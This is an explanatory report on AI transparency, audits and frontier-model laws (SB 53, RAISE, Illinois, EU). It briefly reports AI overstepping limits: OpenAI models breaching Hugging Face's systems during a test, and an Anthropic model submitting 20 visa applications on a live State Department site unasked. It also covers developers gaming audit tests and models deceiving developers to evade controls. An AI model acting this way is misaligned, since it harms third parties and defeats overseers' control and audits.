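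Suppose a lender knows that people with at least €6,000 in savings usually repay. Five people apply, with savings of €1,000, €3,000, €5,000, €7,000 and €9,000, so the lender should approve only the last two. Applicants can borrow from relatives to make their bank balance look larger, at a cost of 0.5 units per €1,000. Approval is worth 1 unit and refusal −1, as in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021). An applicant therefore gains 2 units by turning a refusal into an approval, and will borrow up to €4,000 to do so.

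- If the lender publishes a minimum of €6,000, the applicants with €3,000 and €5,000 top up their balances. The lender approves four people, two of them wrongly.
- If it publishes a minimum of €10,000, the applicants with €7,000 and €9,000 top up and the others give up. All five decisions are right, but the two good borrowers have spent 1.5 and 0.5 units on appearances.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses the term "cost of strategy" for this wasted effort by qualified people. The higher minimum also penalises honest applicants, since the lender would refuse someone with €7,000 who left her balance alone.

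It works only if everyone faces similar costs. If the applicant with €5,000 has richer relatives and pays 0.25 units per €1,000, she can reach €10,000 for 1.25 units. To keep her out, the lender would have to demand more than €13,000, and then neither of the good borrowers would find it worth topping up. With many facts and arbitrary costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

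Secrecy is only a partial defence, because applicants will guess. If the lender keeps its €10,000 minimum secret, the applicant with €7,000 might guess that it is €8,000, add €1,000 and be refused. The lender set the minimum high because it expected good borrowers to reach it, so in this case it loses a good customer by keeping the minimum secret.

How much gaming a lender should expect depends on which facts it uses. A bank balance is easy to inflate for a day, but a record of missed payments is hard to fake. Someone who starts paying on time to improve her score may really become a better risk. In the Danish admissions study, applicants' stated choices improved the predictions but were open to manipulation. The game shows only what could happen. SCHUFA could measure what people actually do, now that it publishes its points, by checking whether high scores still predict repayment as well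 as they did at first.

Developers can game audits in the same way. Casper, Kolt and colleagues warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a developer who knows an auditor's tests can change how the model responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep some of their test questions secret.

### Copying a model from its outputs

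Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and written reasoning is especially useful for it. A competitor that asks a hard maths question and sees two pages of reasoning can train its model to reproduce every step. If it sees only the answer, its model still has to find a method. The competitor pays only for the query, whereas the original developer paid for a great many failed attempts during reinforcement learning before its model reasoned that well.

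Developers therefore have a commercial reason to hide the raw chain of thought and show users a summary. This makes it harder for outsiders to investigate what a model did, since the summary may leave out a crucial sentence.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly evaded regional restrictions by buying access through resellers, and some allegedly targeted chains of thought. The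 agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to the scale of these campaigns and to the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

Part of this account cannot be right as written, because two of the models it names came out too late. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models to train later versions of its own, but the agencies did not say so.

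China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson described distillation as common practice, said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry also rejected the advisory. The commerce ministry defended distillation in general but did not address the models on the agencies' lists, so the two governments disagree at least as much about what is acceptable as about what happened.

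One of the agencies' recommendations would make AI less transparent. They want developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers, and Hsiao (2026) notes in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that developers would not tell the user. One warning sign the agencies list is a new account that immediately runs at maximum usage. An independent researcher who tests a model with thousands of automated questions could look much the same, and might unknowingly publish results based on altered answers.

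### Leaks through explanations

Researchers have shown that explanations can leak facts about a model's training data and reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model. Some leakage is hard to avoid because, by the definition that Günther, Szabados and colleagues use, an explanation is informative only if it narrows down how the model behaves on other inputs, which is what someone trying to copy the model wants to know.

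The lender in the previous section told a refused applicant that €15,000 more income, or one fewer missed payment, would have been enough. A competitor who read this would learn that the lender's formula penalises a missed payment at least as heavily as it rewards €15,000 of income. Each further explanation would reveal a little more. Explanations can also expose other people's information. If a medical model's diagnosis were explained by showing the most similar past cases, doctors would find the explanation easy to follow, but it might reveal one patient's records to another.

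The amount of information disclosed is a poor guide to how sensitive it is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that people can infer a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it gives to possible outputs. Casper and colleagues think that showing auditors a small subset of a model's parameters is unlikely to pose a significant security risk.

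### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They said the weaknesses were mathematical, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

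The main argument for withholding such details is that defenders move more slowly than attackers. A bank may need years to replace its encryption, while an attacker could start working on a method the day it is published. Organisations can also protect themselves without the details by moving to the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and, according to the companies, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

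Withholding the details also left people unable to judge the risk. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US government notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that keep sensitive information safe. Both could be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers could not check. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Bitcoin owners could not tell from the companies' statement whether the flaws affected the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures.

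The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to fix them. She opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) If she is right, secrecy only gives organisations time to replace the threatened systems, and its value depends on how quickly they do so.

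Secrecy also prevents open inquiry and independent review, which Goldwasser credits for much of modern cryptography's strength. Anthropic had allowed such review five days earlier, when it published separate findings about lattice cryptography, one of the main foundations of post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser writes that the attack described in those findings would need astronomical computing resources to threaten systems in use today. Anthropic most likely published these findings and withheld the other discovery because someone could exploit the withheld one sooner.

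### Showing the information to fewer people

The usual reply to these concerns is that a developer can give auditors, a regulator or a court access to information without publishing it.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What the public still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors query the model (black-box access) | The model's internals | Whether the auditors asked the right questions |
| Auditors examine and modify the model (white-box access) | The parameters, if they stay on the developer's servers | Whether the auditors interpreted the internals correctly |
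| Auditors read internal documents (documentary access) | Training data, test results and records of decisions | Whether the auditors saw every relevant document |
| The developer files information confidentially | Whatever the regulator or court keeps sealed | Whether officials understood it and acted on it |
| The developer publishes a cryptographic proof | The parameters | Whether the proven property is the one that matters |

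Casper and colleagues compare black-box and white-box access using the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. With black-box access, she can try many prompts, but finding no pandering does not show that it never happens. White-box access lets her test whether a classifier can use the model's activations to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, she has stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to their politics. She could also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed come back.

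Documents provide evidence about the developer's conduct that nobody can get from the model alone. An auditor can learn which problems internal tests revealed, what the developer did about them and why it made particular design choices. Sharing some of these documents carries little risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats information about a company's structure as the clearest case for unrestricted access, because much of it is already public or nearly so. Technical information carries the highest security risk, but auditors need it to give assurances about the model itself.

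*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as a minimum, partly because it shows how the system would behave in practice. It would not show this if a developer mistook the auditor for someone trying to copy the system and secretly altered the answers. The paper also observes that stronger access brings auditors closer to reproducing the system, so access that improves the audit also raises the risk of copying.

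Developers can reduce this risk by running the auditors' tests on their own servers, so the parameters never leave, or by having auditors work on site. Contracts can also penalize leaks. Casper and colleagues compare this with international inspections of nuclear facilities. They also suggest employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

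Auditors have often had too little time to fully use their access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit and very roughly estimates the cost of each. The lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and costs $300,000 to $600,000. It can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but auditors rely largely on what the company tells them and would miss deliberate concealment. The second level takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether staff followed its release rules, though they could still miss a secret training run. The two highest levels could expose most concealment or even determined deception,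 but would cost several million dollars a year. Neither was feasible when the paper was published in January 2026.

### Confidential filing

A developer can also give information confidentially to a regulator or court. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling already uses this approach when a company claims trade secrecy. A judge can then check whether the explanation given to an applicant is true without competitors seeing the formula. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for audits, in which boards and sometimes regulators receive the full report and everyone else receives a redacted version.

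Unlike an auditor whom the company invites, a court or regulator may have the power to demand more documents or impose a penalty. This comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than publication does, since readers of a published report cannot make the company answer their questions. But the public has to trust that officials have the time and expertise to understand what they receive. Confidential filing also does little for an applicant who wants to plan ahead, because she learns no more about the rule than before. (Several laws on frontier models let developers redact what they publish, which the next section covers.)

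### Proving a property without revealing the model

The previous section described how a lender could prove that it applied the same secret formula to everyone. A developer could use a similar method, called a zero-knowledge proof, to show that a secret model passes a test:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's parameters, which fixes them without revealing them.
2. A regulator then publishes 1,000 new test questions, which the developer could not have used in training.
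3. The developer runs the committed model on the questions and publishes a proof that it answered at least 950 correctly.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the parameters.

The proof would not show that the questions covered the most dangerous cases. It also would not show that the company gives its customers the same model. For that, the company would have to attach a proof to every answer. If a lender proved a statistic about its past decisions, someone would also have to confirm that the records were complete, because the calculation can be correct even if the lender left out half the refusals.

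Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on very large models. An alternative is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where an auditor's test can run on a developer's model while both stay secret. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but as of January only on small systems not in commercial use.

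Proofs of this kind also depend on the security of the cryptography behind them. Brundage and colleagues warned that even their strictest audits could fail because of an unknown weakness in a well-studied cryptographic algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI have since found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell which methods of proof, if any, are affected.

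### Who checks a claim of secrecy

A company that keeps information secret may be protecting the public, its profits or its reputation. Outsiders can tell which only if someone independent sees what it withheld.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR then assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

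Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

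METR also saw a private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

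The public wording matched the central estimate but did not show how close or uncertain it was. A competitor would have gained little from reading "about 2", so commercial secrecy is a weak justification for leaving out this detail. The omission also affects how people judge the risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

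These reviews show that an outsider can test a claim of secrecy, but METR could not overrule one. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. METR has had similar access elsewhere. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in previous evaluations. All of this depended on the companies' consent, whereas a court reviewing a claim of trade secrecy under the GDPR does not need the company's agreement.

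Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on what to disclose about the cryptography findings and when. The companies did not name an independent reviewer who could later report on whether the secrecy was justified. They also gave no date for publishing the details, although the case for withholding them will weaken as organisations move to the new standards.

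## What must developers of the most capable models publish, and what do they publish?

The developers of the most capable AI models must publish how they test for catastrophic risks and summarise the results. California has required this since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will from 2027. In the EU, developers give officials more detail about these risks but publish less. None of these laws requires developers to be able to explain how their models work, and only Illinois will require a yearly outside audit of whether developers do what they said they would.

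### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication). Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most of the duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

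A startup that trains such a model but earns only $100 million must publish basic information that it could write in an afternoon without testing the model. By the day it releases the model, it must publish its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

If the company had revenue of $600 million, it would also have to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. Many developers already publish such information in system cards, and a system card can serve as the report under SB 53.

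The framework is a separate public document about how the company manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased parameters from theft and how it handles risks from its own use of the model. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must follow the framework it publishes. If it significantly changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

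Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition would not cover a model that unfairly refused loans to thousands of people.

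Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries and all incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. A company that uses a powerful model only internally doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they found the cryptographic weaknesses described in the previous section.

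Under SB 53, developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. But the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments, so a company can leave out a number without redacting anything. Anthropic, for example, left its central estimate of how much AI had sped up its research out of its public risk report.

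Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. The startup in the example has legal duties, but the law sets no civil penalty for ignoring them.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the amendments brought the act close to California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same thresholds and definitions as California's law and allows the same redactions.

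California requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. The difference could matter in court, because a company that published two vague paragraphs on testing would have a weaker defence in New York.

New York also puts a new office within its financial regulator in charge. Large developers must give the office a statement that identifies the company and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed. It can make rules, and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more, such as further information after an incident. New York's requirements could therefore grow without another vote in the legislature, whereas California's officials can only recommend new definitions.

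The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to determine whether they have substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports. Those rules require developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor will check whether they did, but doesn't have to judge whether the frameworks were good enough.

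The company chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do with financial audits. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It is unclear how much state officials will see, because the Act entitles them to the report "with redactions" but elsewhere exempts unredacted copies in their possession from public-records requests.

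According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some obligations, including the duty to publish a framework, start a year later. In 2027, large developers will therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This should make little difference in practice, because California already requires one.

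### The European rules

The EU's AI Act sets duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. In the European Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and, for text and images collected from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. A newspaper could learn from this that its website was a major source, but not which articles the provider used.

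Providers must also prepare technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request, and give information to companies that build products on the model. Free, open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their risk framework and a detailed report on each model, and in many cases must have independent evaluators test the model. They publish summaries of these documents only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused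 to sign.

The table compares the four laws. In all three US states, a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
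| Public risk information | Framework and summaries of assessments | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries where necessary, under the code |
| Only to government | Internal-use assessments, incident reports | The same | The same | Full framework and model reports, incident reports |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
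| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Providers of models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

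The AI Office can also demand documents, test the model and impose fines. These powers bring the EU closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than publication alone would.

### No duty to make a model explainable

None of the four laws requires a developer to explain a model's outputs or understand its internal workings. The three state laws cover tests, safeguards, incidents and company procedures. A company could comply with all of them without knowing why its model behaves as it does, if it described its tests and their results honestly.

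The EU comes slightly closer to requiring explanations. Developers' technical documentation must cover the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise and, where applicable, the relevance of its parameters. This mostly explains the developer's decisions, and it goes to officials, who would still not learn why the model gave a particular answer.

A company's own promises could still make explainability legally binding. If a large developer wrote in its framework that it would not release a model whose chain of thought had become unreadable, California could penalise it for releasing one. SB 53 does not require such a promise. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning had become less informative, but the card could have satisfied the law without that finding.

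### How to estimate whether a model is covered

People can estimate how much computation it took to train a language model with the approximation

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more operations per parameter.

A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens used about

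6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The largest Llama 3.1 model took more training compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but less than California's 10²⁶. To reach California's threshold with a model of about that size, a developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

The approximation covers only the initial training. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant modifications by the developer, so another 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would bring this model over the threshold. Outsiders rarely know how much compute a company used in these later stages, and may have to rely on its statement that a model falls below the threshold.

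Some designs also use only part of the model for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below both thresholds, even though the model has more than twice as many parameters as the one in the first example.

### Whether computation is the right trigger

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations first appeared in a US executive order in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues that the threshold has no strong technical basis. It cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

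That would be many more models than legislators had in mind, but not necessarily many more companies, since one developer may release several models a year. Developers below the revenue threshold would only have to provide the short report, make honest statements about catastrophic risk and report incidents. The warning about a "compliance tax" of audits and risk frameworks therefore applies mainly to companies that can afford them.

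The opposite problem, that capable models can fall below the threshold, is more serious. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed fell by two thirds every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and less than the EU's threshold after three.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Its example is the cost of answering questions on a science test, so the estimate does not directly measure training computation. But it suggests that much cheaper models soon gain capabilities that once required an expensive one.

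Distillation widens the gap. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of a stronger model's output would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, however much computation went into the stronger model. New York's original law covered some distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision. A company could therefore copy many of a regulated model's abilities into one that no state law covers.

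Small models can also be dangerous. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that changes its strategy as it spreads. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with such models but do not require it.

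Legislators have three ways to make the trigger more accurate. One is a revenue test, which exempts small companies but would also exempt a laboratory with billions in investment and few customers. Revenue measures whether a developer can afford to comply, but low revenue doesn't make its model any safer.

A capability test would address the risk directly. EU law already defines systemic risk partly by comparison with the most advanced models. A developer above the 10²⁵ threshold can argue its model is less capable than those models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

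A company can estimate how much computation it will use before it starts training a model, but nobody knows the model's capabilities until it has been trained and tested. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider this when it recommends changes to the definitions, along with whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. Computation therefore makes sense as a first filter, with capability tests to add or remove models afterwards.

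The simplest remedy is to update the threshold. The European Commission can do this without new legislation. In California, a state department must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but the legislature can ignore them.

### Incidents that fall below the threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test with inadequate safeguards. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

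California's answer follows from how SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

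A model that breaks into another company's computers may fit none of these definitions if nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion. New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so their 72-hour deadlines would not have helped.

Anthropic disclosed a less serious case in October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

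Nobody was harmed, but the model had acted on a live government website without being instructed to. Accident investigators in other fields learn a great deal from near misses like this. GovAI writes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, by the companies their agents breached, and by government evaluators. If reporting near misses remains voluntary, the companies that disclose the most may appear to have the worst safety records.

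California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymised, combined information, so readers will not be able to tell which company had an incident. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's by January 2029.

### System cards before and after SB 53

According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 legally requires practices that large companies already claimed to follow. This might matter because, before the law, companies sometimes published safety documentation late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its first model card about three weeks later, with few details of its safety tests. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 when it released the model in April 2025,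 saying it was not a frontier model.

These cases predate SB 53, so they are not evidence of violations. The law requires a company to publish its report before or when it makes the model available to others, so a delay of several weeks would be much harder to defend today if a similar model met the computation threshold.

A company could still argue for delaying a report in two ways. First, SB 53 does not count sharing a model as deployment if the main purpose is to let others develop or evaluate it, and a company might claim that purpose for a "preview" or "experimental" version. This argument would weaken as more people used that version for ordinary work. Second, a company might say that an updated model is not substantially different from the old one. Its own framework must describe how it decides this, so the company has considerable control over when it owes a new report.

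Reports with too little detail are a harder problem than late ones. SB 53 requires summaries of test results but does not set a minimum number of tests or require enough detail for anyone to repeat them. A company could write one paragraph on biological weapons saying that its model stayed below the company's threshold. An expert could not tell from this whether the test was difficult or how close the model came to the threshold.

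In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied.

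An outside group could make this complaint only because OpenAI had published specific commitments. The case also shows that SB 53 gives companies an incentive to promise less or write more vaguely, since that makes it harder to catch them breaking their word. A New York State Senate bill from May 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would set minimum standards for frameworks, limiting how far companies could weaken theirs.

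### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team first published in October 2023. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. The indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computation; the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and what happens after release, such as who uses it and with what effects.

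The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 58 in May 2024. In the third edition, which Alexander Wan and colleagues published in December 2025, it fell to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Most of the large frontier developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

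The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 reflects changes in the test and in the group of companies, as well as real changes in openness. The 2024 edition invited companies to submit information, and many included details they had not disclosed before. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Comparing the same companies on the indicators that stayed the same would give a more reliable picture of the trend.

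The researchers found that companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation used for training, and how people use the models and with what effects. This finding does not depend on comparing years. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require almost none of this information, so companies could comply fully with all three and still leave these gaps in the index. The EU's training-data summary covers part of the gap on training data, and a separate California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data.

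The index also cannot show whether a disclosure is true or useful. A company gets the same point for an accurate statement as for an inaccurate one that nobody has challenged. Because the indicators measure disclosure, a company could also score highly for a model that no one can explain.

### Who checks the published claims

California's SB 53 doesn't require an independent check of what a developer publishes. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, criticizes oversight for relying almost entirely on what developers choose to say. The writer has an interest in this criticism, having helped design one of the proposed remedies, but it accurately describes SB 53.

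California has some indirect checks. SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on the investigation of what they reported. A false claim in a system card may therefore come to light if someone who worked on the tests reports it. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

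Illinois relies on auditors as well as whistleblowers. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the state's audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the process works. The first audits are more than a year away, and their value will depend partly on how specific companies' frameworks are, because an auditor can check a promise to run a named test before every release much more easily than a promise to "consider appropriate evaluations". Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its own law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

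AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against audits, since an auditor can check whatever tests a company currently uses.

### Federal proposals in autumn 2026

Congress has been considering a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It uses the same computation threshold as the three states and builds on the idea of independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would check developers' systems. The Washington Examiner piece supports this remedy.

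The White House has relied more on voluntary arrangements. In October, it and several leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes this as a path towards self-regulation and welcomes much of it, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A voluntary commitment can be more detailed than a law and quicker to change, but a company can also abandon it when it becomes inconvenient.

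After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

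The federal government may also need to disclose more about its own decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models using unspecified criteria. If so, a developer could publish everything the states require and the public still would not know why the government had blocked its model.

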